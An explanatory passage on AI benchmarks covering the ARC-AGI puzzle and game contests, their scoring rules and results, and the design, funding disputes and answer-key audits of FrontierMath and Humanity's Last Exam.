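Scores can also leak information about a hidden test set. Contestants in four ARC-AGI-1 competitions received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If a contestant adds a routine for completing symmetrical patterns and the score rises by one point, the contestant learns that one of the hidden tasks probably involves symmetry. After thousands of such trials, the entries may fit those 100 tasks better than they would fit new ones. In the ARC-AGI-2 contests, entrants see only their semi-private scores while they can still change their entries. They get their private scores after the contest has closed and they have published their code.

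### The contest rules

The contest runs on Kaggle, an online platform for machine-learning competitions. Contestants upload a program, and Kaggle runs it on four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors, which are modest by the standards of AI companies. The program has twelve hours to attempt all 240 hidden tasks. It has no internet access, so it can't send the tasks anywhere or use commercial models such as GPT or Claude. To be eligible for a prize, entrants must release their work under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Under the 2026 rules, set out in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the largest prize goes to the top eligible score, however low, and the 85% mark on the private set applies only to a smaller bonus prize.

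ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task. Nguyen and Trinh calculated how much output this limit allows from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). The four processors can produce about 21 million tokens, or word fragments, in twelve hours. That leaves about 62,000 tokens for each test input, enough for one long attempt but not two.

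Under such a limit, the score depends heavily on engineering. Nguyen and Trinh's first version of a Qwen3.8-27B entry scored 26.81% on the semi-private set, and they raised this to 44.03% mostly by changing how they ran the model. For example, they started a long first attempt at every input before any second attempt, and they had the model write a program to check its answer against the example pairs. The foundation had measured the unmodified model at 42.4% without the time limit. A model can therefore score low in the contest even if it would have solved many more puzzles with more time, which makes contest failures weaker evidence of inability.

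### Program search and the 2020 contest

The winner of the first Kaggle contest, in 2020, scored 20% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1 using program search. In this method, a developer writes a library of basic operations, such as rotating a grid, finding the largest object or changing a colour, and the computer tries combinations of them on the example inputs. It keeps any combination that reproduces all the example outputs and applies it to the test input.

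The worked puzzle needs a program of about four steps: find the shape with the most cells, read the colour of the other shape, paint the first shape that colour, and erase the second. A library of 100 operations allows 100 million four-step programs, which a computer can search, but 10¹⁶ eight-step programs, which are impractical to search blindly. A program that reproduces every example can also be wrong. If the worked puzzle had only its first two pairs, a program that kept the longer shape would fit them as well as one that kept the shape with more cells.

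The winner's score of 20% understates how vulnerable the test was to brute-force search. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private tasks, and most of the successful entries used some form of brute-force search. No single entry came close to that total, which depends on knowing afterward which entries solved which tasks. Still, Chollet and his colleagues took the figure as a sign that nearly half of the tasks might be solvable with computing power and little reasoning.

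Pure program search still solves some ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public evaluation set, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Combined with the 2025 contest winner's system, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, but the search may have added little. In Nguyen and Trinh's runs, the model that the 2025 winners released averaged 28.96% by itself, and scores from repeated runs of identical versions had a standard deviation of about two points.

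### Test-time training and the 2024 contest

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only to about 34%. The ARChitects then won the 2024 contest with 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but could not win a prize because it did not publish its solution.

The ARChitects used test-time training. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after its developer finishes training it. In test-time training, the system adjusts the parameters again for each puzzle by training on that puzzle's example pairs.

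Three pairs are very little to train on, so contestants create more exercises from them. They can hide the third pair's output, treat the first two pairs as the examples, and train the model to produce the hidden output. Hiding each pair's output in turn gives three exercises. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each, or 24 in all, and exchanging the colours gives many more. The worked puzzle's rule still holds after these changes because it doesn't depend on direction or particular colours. Some rules in real puzzles do, and for those the changes can mislead the model.

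After this extra training, the ARChitects' system generated several likely answers. It then rotated and reflected each one and preferred answers that the model gave a high probability in every orientation, because an answer that seems likely in only one is less trustworthy.

Test-time training is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence than blind search is, because the system learns something about each new rule during the test. But the ARChitects had trained their model on grid puzzles before the contest, so it wasn't relying only on the few examples in each task. Shortly after the contest, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task.

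### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

Chollet and his colleagues had started work on a replacement in late 2021, long before these results, partly because the puzzles were vulnerable to brute-force search and the 100 private tasks had been used repeatedly. They also thought the public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones, which made scores on the two hard to compare. The puzzles were also too easy to reveal differences among very able people, some of whom could solve more than 97% of them without much effort.

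ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules harder to find by search. Its grids are generally larger and contain more objects, and most tasks combine several rules. In one task, the solver crops the picture to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects in it, and fits each into a hole of the same shape. In another, the solver places objects in sequence, and each object's position depends on where the last one went. In a third, the solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid indicated by the colour of an outline.

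Some tasks also define their own symbols. In one, a key shows coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes, and the solver must colour every other shape to match the rectangle with the same number of holes. A program search can handle this only if its library includes an operation like "look up the colour in a key", and each such addition increases the number of possible programs.

Scores collapsed. These are results on the semi-private sets as of May 2025:

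| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects (2024 contest winners) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Icecuber (2020 contest) | 17.0% | 1.6% |

Each of the 120 tasks is worth about 0.8 points, and Chollet and his colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise. The collapse in scores shows that systems had solved half of the older puzzles without a skill that carried over to longer combinations of the same basic ideas. The new puzzles are also harder for people, who took an average of 2.7 minutes to complete one, but ordinary people could still solve them.

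### From 24% to 91%

In 2025 the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, at a computing cost of 20 cents per task. Its two members, NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, built on the ARChitects' method. They trained a model of about 4 billion parameters on a very large number of artificial puzzles, then trained it again on each puzzle during the test. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new kind of model that revises a whole grid repeatedly instead of writing it out cell by cell.

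The results of the 2026 contest came out on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The four shared a $150,000 bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports the same score and attributes it to the hidden part of the test.

A score of 91.25% is 109.5 of the 120 private tasks, where the half comes from partial credit on tasks with several test inputs. The pass mark is 102 tasks. If the private tasks are like a random sample from a much larger pool, the standard error at Chen's score is about 2.6 points, so a lucky selection of tasks probably doesn't explain a result more than six points above the pass mark.

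Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes describes how Chen's system works. Two papers by other contestants give some idea of what changed in a year. Nguyen and Trinh tried three models on the contest hardware, and their best semi-private scores were:

- 34.86% with NVARC's model, after further training on real ARC tasks
- 44.03% with Qwen3.8-27B
- 56.67% with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger open model that uses only a small part of itself for each token.

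Better open models therefore explain only part of the improvement. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports 87.22% on the public leaderboard with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, about 30 points more than Nguyen and Trinh got from the same model under the same limits.

Frieder's system descends from program search. Several copies of the model work separately on a puzzle, writing and testing programs, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The model proposes programs that are likely to fit, so the system doesn't have to try millions of combinations blindly. Much of Frieder's work went into making the model run on four small processors. The model has 125 billion parameters, by Nguyen and Trinh's count, and would fill about 250 gigabytes at the usual precision, but the processors have 96 gigabytes of memory in total. Frieder removed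 parts of the model that contributed little and stored much of the rest at only three bits per parameter. One of the submissions also used a version of the model that had received extra training by trial and error. Frieder attributes the result to the combination of many such choices rather than to any single one.

The contest checks premise 1, that the items were unseen, about as strongly as a test can, because outsiders never see the private tasks and the programs run offline. It offers much less support for premise 2, that nobody specially prepared the system. ARC Prize describes Kaggle entries as purpose-built for the contest, and the contestants had more than a year to study the format of ARC-AGI-2. Since four teams passed under these conditions, it is hard to argue that only a general system could reach 85%. It is less clear how specialized the four winning systems are. Frieder used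 the same base model for the ARC-AGI-3 games, with a different procedure around it, so at least some of what top entries rely on isn't specific to grid puzzles.

### Commercial models on ARC-AGI-2

Commercial models do not face the twelve-hour limit. The foundation's leaderboard includes them if a full run costs less than $10,000, and reports the cost per task next to the score. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at 81 cents per task. The same model scored 54% at $31 per task when run with software by the start-up Poetiq that repeatedly checks and improves answers. In December, Poetiq reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for less than $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), but that result was on the public tasks.

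The 95.0% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is higher than any of these and 3.75 points above Chen's score. The gap with Chen is only four or five tasks, which is too small to conclude much from. The contest also gave Chen's system a small fixed budget, while commercial models have no such restriction. Even a single model's score can depend heavily on the amount of computing it uses. The foundation measured Qwen3.8-27B at 22.8% on its low reasoning setting and at 42.4% on its highest.

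These scores are so high that ARC-AGI-2 can no longer separate the strongest systems well. ARC Prize had already announced in its March 2026 rules that this would be the test's last year as an official Kaggle contest.

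## How the ARC-AGI-3 games are built and scored

In March 2026 ARC Prize moved from static puzzles to turn-based games. In a grid puzzle, the examples contain all the evidence the solver gets, and the solver knows the answer must be another grid. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, players have to gather evidence by making moves and seeing what happens, and nobody tells them the goal. The prompt for AI models mentions only that they are playing a game and should win it.

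The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, names four abilities that the games are meant to test:

- exploration, which is getting information by acting instead of waiting for it
- modelling, which is turning observations into a theory that predicts what each move will do
- goal-setting, which is deciding what to aim for when nobody has said
- planning and execution, which is finding moves that lead to the goal and changing course when something unexpected happens.

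The grid puzzles already tested modelling. A game needs all four abilities at once, so a low score doesn't show which of them a system lacks.

### What a player sees and does

On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Sometimes several grids appear in quick succession as an animation, such as an object moving across the screen. The player then makes one move. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, press an undo key or click any cell. Nothing changes between moves, so fast reactions are no advantage.

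The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes several of the public games. In one, cd82, the player controls a container of paint and has to reproduce a target picture shown in the top left of the screen. One key rotates the container and another pours the paint. The player has to line the container up before dipping it. A new player knows none of this and sees only coloured cells that change after a key press.

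The public games have between six and ten levels each. The first level is deliberately easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers reject games that have a single mechanic and merely get bigger. They aim for games that a person can finish in about 20 minutes.

Like the grid puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge, which here includes simple physics such as falling and bouncing. The designers avoid numbers, letters, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go". They publish each game under a four-character code such as cd82 and keep its working name secret, because a descriptive name could reveal what the game is about.

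### How the designers keep the games unfamiliar

Members of the public tried 414 candidate games, and the benchmark contains 135 games. Each had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. The designers consider two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Taken literally, this rule excludes only near-duplicates. Suppose the shortest solution to each of two games is 200 lines long, and 160 of those lines are the same. A program for both games then needs 240 lines, 40% fewer than two separate programs would, so the games count as different. They would fail only if the same 200 lines solved both, because a program that solves both can't be shorter than the shortest program for either. Most of the variety in the set must therefore come from the designers, who review every concept together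 before anyone builds it.

The designers also check that pressing keys at random is unlikely to win. They let a random player make up to a million moves, and it must not beat any level after the tutorial. For a more exact check, they map the positions a player can reach in a level and the moves that connect them, then estimate how often random play would win. The limit is one win in 10,000 attempts, except in tutorial levels, where the designers accept occasional lucky wins. The paper gives the chance of a random win on the first level of the public game ls20 as 1 in 355.

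The third safeguard is how the designers divided the games. ARC-AGI-2 has far more public tasks than hidden ones, but ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The hidden games are harder, and most of their mechanics do not appear in the public games. The designers chose this split to make training on imitations of the public games less useful.

As a result, scores on the public games are a poor guide to scores on the hidden ones. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 13.33% on the public games in July 2026 and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. One of the leading contestants told ARC Prize that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

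### The scoring formula

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level, let h be the human baseline and a the number of moves that the AI system made. Then:

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

game score = Σ (level number × level score) ÷ Σ (level number)

total score = average of all the game scores

An unfinished level scores zero. A game score also can't exceed the sum of the finished levels' numbers divided by the sum of all the level numbers. In a game with five levels, the numbers add up to 15, so a system that finishes only the first four can score at most 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%. Without this limit, very fast play on those four levels would give 76.7%.

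The baseline h is the median number of moves among first-time players who finished the level. If the number of these players is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. At launch, h was the second-best player's count and no level could score more than 1. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), both rules changed on 14 April.

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the scoring changes. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option led to the shortest route, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. Also, players who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still scored below 100%. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

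The designers score each level separately because levels differ in length. In the public game vc33, people need fewer than five moves for level 1 and about 50 for level 6. If the formula used total moves, wasting five moves on level 6 would lower a system's score as much as taking twice as many moves as people on level 1. Later levels count for more because a player can sometimes win the early ones by luck.

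The technical paper gives two different maximum scores for a level. Its text gives 115%, but its formula limits the ratio h ÷ a to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows about 132%. ARC Prize's current documentation also gives 115%. The maximum affects how far fast levels can make up for a slow one. Suppose a system gets the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, and the baseline for the last level is 50 moves. It can take up to 59 moves on the last level and still score 100% for the game if the maximum is 115%, or up to 83 moves if the maximum is 132%.

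A system can score 100% without matching the median player on every level, although ARC Prize describes the score that way. It can be slower than the median player on a few levels if it is faster on others in the same game. But a high score in one game can't offset a low score in another, because no game score can exceed 100%. A total of 100% therefore requires a system to finish every level of every game.

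### A worked score

Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent finishes four of them:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's moves | Level score | Level number × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.03. Dividing by 15 gives a game score of about 27%, well below the 66.7% limit.

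Other reasonable scoring rules would give the same performance a very different score. The agent finished 80% of the levels. It would score 67% if later levels counted for more but the number of moves didn't matter, and 41% if the formula used h ÷ a without squaring it.

The score can therefore differ from the share of games a system solves. An agent that finishes every level of every game, but always takes twice as many moves as a human, scores 25%. An agent that matches the human number of moves on the first three levels of each five-level game and then gets stuck scores 40%, although it never finishes a game.

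### Launch scores

At launch, every leading model scored below 1% on the semi-private games. The technical paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. ARC Prize's launch post put "frontier AI" at 0.26% and humans at 100%. The human figure means that at least two people had finished each game.

A score of 0.5% is very low even under this formula. In a game with six levels, finishing only the tutorial at human speed earns 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. A model that did this in one game out of ten and scored zero in the rest would average about 0.5%.

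The foundation stops a run when the model has used five times the human median number of moves on a level, because a full test of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. According to the paper, this hardly affects the score, since a level finished in five times the human moves earns only 4%. That is true of the level on which the run ends, but the model also never reaches the later levels, which count for more and which it might have played better.

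### Objections to the formula

Critics objected to the formula almost immediately. In posts reproduced in a Hacker News thread, the commenter scaling01 complained that the score does not show how many levels a model completed, that squaring makes slow play look like failure, and that the second-best human is not a fair standard for ordinary people. ARC Prize dropped the second-best standard within three weeks of the launch. *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. momom2 argues that the formula is close to a yes-or-no test because it penalizes anything below human level and hides anything above it.

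The designers reply that they want the score to separate nearly human play from much worse play. Without squaring, a system that needed twice as many moves as people would still get half the credit. They also want to discourage brute force. The two best entries in a 2025 preview contest both explored as many moves as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination, and scored 12.58% and 6.71%.

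Because of the limit on moves, every finished level earns at least 4%, so a rule that gave full credit for finished levels could raise a score by a factor of 25 at most. Under that rule, Opus 4.6 would have scored no more than 12.5%. The squared formula made the gap at launch look bigger, but the models would have done badly even under this much more generous rule.

Below human level, systems get partial credit that shrinks as they use more moves. A system earns 83% on a level for using 10% more moves than the baseline, 44% for 50% more, and 25% for twice as many. momom2 is right about performance above human level, though, because under the current rules a system gets the maximum for a level once it uses about 7% fewer moves than the baseline. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with the software that kept its reasoning between moves, used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average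 and got almost no extra credit for it.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems that could finish the games to need many more moves than people. In September 2026 it reported that brute-force methods still do, but that the leading models mostly play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the mechanics. These models' scores now depend mainly on how many levels they finish, so squaring matters less than either side expected.

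Another objection is that the formula counts moves but not computation. As The Decoder pointed out at the launch, only actions that change the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one. It could examine thousands of possible continuations before making a single efficient move, which a person could not do in a 20-minute session.

The designers acknowledge that time and computing power are resources too, and call their choice to measure only moves "opinionated". They argue mainly that the number of moves measures how much experience of a new game a player needs, and that it allows a direct comparison between people and machines. Counting moves also fits Chollet's definition of intelligence, which divides by priors and experience and has no term for computation. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots the cost of computation against the score. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817,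 or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Counting moves seems a reasonable way to measure exploration, because until a player knows the rules, thinking longer can't fully replace trying things out. A simulation based on wrong rules gives wrong answers. Move counts seem less suited to measuring planning. Once a model has worked out the rules, it can search for a short solution without lowering its score, so a low move count could result from either a clever plan or an enormous search.

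Another, smaller problem with comparing moves is that the prompt in the technical paper includes an instruction to win but no mention that moves count. A careful player who didn't know this might make a few extra moves to test a theory. According to ARC Prize, the human testers received the same information as the models, so neither side had an advantage, but some of the differences in efficiency may reflect caution rather than ability.

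### Three kinds of error in 160 runs

To find out why models scored so low, the foundation examined 160 runs by two newer models and the reasoning they wrote down as they played. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports semi-private scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, and identifies three common kinds of error. The Decoder describes these errors with examples.

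The most common error was to notice what a move did without working out what it was for. In the paint game cd82, Opus 4.7 had recorded by its fourth move that one key rotates the container, and by its sixth that another pours paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture. Of the four abilities, it had succeeded at exploration but failed at modelling.

Models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, often because of a slight visual resemblance, and then used their moves to play the wrong game. Their wide knowledge, usually an advantage in a test, led to errors here. GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks.

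The third error was to learn the wrong lesson from winning a level. In the game ka59, players have to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 played as if clicking would teleport its character, and it finished the first level in 37 moves because the layout was simple enough for this to work. It treated the win as confirmation, kept clicking on targets in level 2 and never recovered. This also supports giving the first level so little weight. In ka59, which has seven levels, the first counts for only 1/28 of the game score.

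The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and keep it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to find the right one, but often didn't act on it. In the game ar25, both models noticed that objects moved as mirror images. Opus used this to win the first level but then started following rules it had made up, while GPT-5.5 went on to consider whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

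The foundation presents these as errors of reasoning, but poor memory could cause some of them, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning may fail to connect two observations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives some support for this. No leading model had got past the first level of cd82 with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with different software that let it keep its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the two models in the study, so its result doesn't show that poor memory caused their errors.

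### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 to the first eligible entry to score 100%. The rules on internet access and publishing code were the same as in the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Frieder reports that entries were limited to nine hours on a single graphics processor.

Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, which won on ARC-AGI-2, came second. Nobody claimed the grand prize, which carries over to the next annual contest. The winning score could mean that the system finished every level with about 17% more moves than the human baseline, or that it matched the baseline's move count but finished levels worth only 73% of the total. If the system resembles the leading commercial models, the second explanation is closer to the truth.

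Tufa Labs reached first place at the end of June with The Duck, a system in which a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, wrote and ran Python code to study the game and choose its moves. When the model's working memory filled up, the system deleted the oldest messages. The team had tried giving the model hand-designed tools, but found they made it play worse. The team attributed its progress to better models and to showing them the game as a picture as well as text.

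Frieder's system manages its memory more carefully. It tries a few moves at a time to test an idea, and it keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. It has to test a theory before relying on it and can return to earlier observations, which directly addresses two of the errors in the 160 runs. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which is higher than the winning score, but the public leaderboard doesn't decide the prizes.

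By the time the contest results came out, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the software that preserves its reasoning. Like other commercial models, it could not enter the contest.

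## Expert question sets with withheld answers

An ARC puzzle is hard because the solver isn't told its rule. Other tests use questions whose rules are in textbooks but which take years of training or hours of work to answer. The best-known are FrontierMath, which covers mathematics; Humanity's Last Exam, which covers about a hundred academic subjects; and GAIA, which consists of small research tasks on the web.

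Special preparation is less of a problem for these sets than for ARC, because practice in number theory builds the skill they test. But a high score is weaker evidence than a high ARC score of how a system would handle something nobody had taught it.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it, and the leading models of the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The core set has 300 problems in three tiers, from hard undergraduate questions to ones a doctoral student might explore early on. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. According to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), each writer did a few weeks of research in their own field and condensed the result into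 a question that a computer could grade.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model can reason for up to a million tokens and run Python code. It submits a small program that outputs its answer, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. The reasoning earns no credit, so answers have to be nearly impossible to guess. One Tier 4 problem writer recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that every answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. Epoch describes a looser format, in which answers are often but not always integers. All but twelve of the problems are unpublished.

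This format leaves out proofs, which are most of what mathematicians produce. A model can also reach the right number without a complete argument. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its problems, but their solutions relied on true assumptions that the models had not justified.

Epoch wrote at the time, when the best score was about 5%, that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the current version. Sina reported on 12 September 2026 that AI models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that AI systems had usually found numerical shortcuts, but that this solution was quite close to his own.

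A score like Astra's is good evidence that a system can derive exact answers to very hard, well-posed problems in many branches of mathematics. It doesn't show whether the system can write a proof that others can follow or think of a question worth asking. Intermediate scores were harder to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a critique from early 2025, noted that OpenAI's o3-mini had solved 28% of the problems in what was then the hardest tier, barely below its average for the whole set. It attributed this to some problems in each tier happening to need few ideas. Readers who can't see the problems cannot check that explanation.

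### OpenAI's access to the problems

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts a January 2025 complaint that the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and that most had believed only Epoch would use them.

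Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems, owned them, and could see the statements and solutions of all but a planned set of 50. The contract barred Epoch from publicly revealing OpenAI's role without the company's permission, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and it conceded that it should have done so more systematically.

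Critics pointed out that there was no known written rule against training on the problems. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them, and OpenAI staff denied using the data to guide o3's development at all. Even without training on the problems, a company that can run them privately could choose the model version that scores best.

Epoch meant the 50 held-out problems to settle such doubts. OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions, so Epoch could test models against answers that no developer had. The set was still unfinished when the dispute broke out in January 2025, so nobody could use it to check o3's score. Even without the solutions, anyone with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them. For Tier 4, Epoch withheld the statements of 20 problems as well.

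Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate results for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model:

| Unpublished problems | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. On Tier 4, the model did better on the problems that OpenAI could not see, which is the opposite of what a leak would produce. On Tiers 1–3, it did better on the problems that OpenAI could see, but 53 problems are too few to tell whether that advantage is real. By the usual calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of about 25 points.

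Results from companies without access to the problems are more convincing. Epoch itself entered the Tier 4 problems into Google's AI co-mathematician, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48, more than GPT-5.4 Pro, though with no limit on computation. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on a corrected version of the benchmark with 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By then, companies evidently did not need access to get a high score. The doubts about o3's 25.2% are harder to dismiss, because in 2024 there was no such result to compare it with.

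Since the dispute, Epoch's policy has been to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It owns its newer set of unsolved problems outright. Anyone can buy the programs that check solutions to these problems, but as of July 2026 only OpenAI had done so, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

### Humanity's Last Exam and screening against models

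The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Experts contributed its 2,500 questions, some of which include images (*SCOPE*, 2025). One question is how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. Of the 2,158 text-only questions, 45% are mathematics, and 76% require a short answer that matches the recorded one, while the rest are multiple choice (*ReThinker*, 2026). The maintainers published the exam's questions with their answers and kept a separate private set to check for overfitting, but the scores that companies report come from the public questions.

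The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam screened every question against the leading models of the time. A short-answer question went on to human reviewers only if all the models got it wrong, and the rule for multiple-choice questions made allowance for models guessing correctly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that passed this screening.

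This screening guarantees low scores for the models used in it. They have already failed nearly all the selected questions, so they can score above zero only through luck or by answering differently the second time. The first published scores, mostly below 10%, therefore don't show that models had little expert knowledge. The organisers had discarded most of the draft questions because at least one model gave the recorded answer. Later gains are more informative because the newer models had no part in the selection.

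Screening also collects mistakes. A model that gives the correct answer to a question with a wrong answer key looks as if it has failed, so the question survives. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer on record, and the models never happen to give one of those wrong answers:

| Sound questions that the models can answer | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share |
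|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |

In this invented example, better models leave a worse set of questions behind. Ambiguous questions survive for the same reason, since a model may choose a reasonable reading that the writer did not intend. Human reviewers have to remove all of these, but the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam were told that they need not fully verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

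### Audits of the answers

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. An AI agent compared the recorded answers with the research literature, and human experts then examined a sample of 150. They judged that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers and supported about 51%. The remaining answers depended on assumptions or interpretation.

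The maintainers responded with their own review, in which specialists re-examined a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and disagreed with the recorded answer about 18% of the time. The maintainers estimated the rate for the whole public set at about 15%, and started a version of the exam that they revise continually. Neither audit measures the error rate exactly, because papers can contradict a correct answer and specialists can be mistaken, but both suggest that more than 10% of the answers in these fields are unreliable.

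If 15% of the answers are wrong, a system that knew every true answer would score about 85%. In September 2026 OpenAI listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%, both with tools. The leader may therefore have about 20 points left to gain instead of 35. A score far above 85% would be reason to suspect that the system had seen the published answers. *ReThinker* puts the average accuracy of human experts above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with these audits.

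High scores on the exam are evidence that a system has specialist knowledge across many academic fields and can derive short answers from it. They don't show that the system could do a specialist's job, where questions rarely have one agreed answer. A lead on one expert question set also doesn't guarantee a lead on another. Astra scores nearly ten points higher than Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's Tier 4 but about eight points lower on this exam.

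FrontierMath turned out to have even more errors. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of its problems were faulty. Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, allowed for an error rate of 10% and concluded that another 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Then OpenAI found more mistakes than expected while testing its models. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to search for suspect problems, which mathematicians reviewed. In June 2026 it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

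All models scored higher on the new version, but their ranking stayed much the same. By October 2025, AI models had solved 57% of the problems in the original set at least once, and the audit later found errors in about 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. Many of the problems that seemed too hard for AI may have been faulty. Very few people can check a problem that takes a specialist several days, so a low score on an expert set is weaker evidence of inability than a low score on puzzles that ordinary people have solved.

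### GAIA

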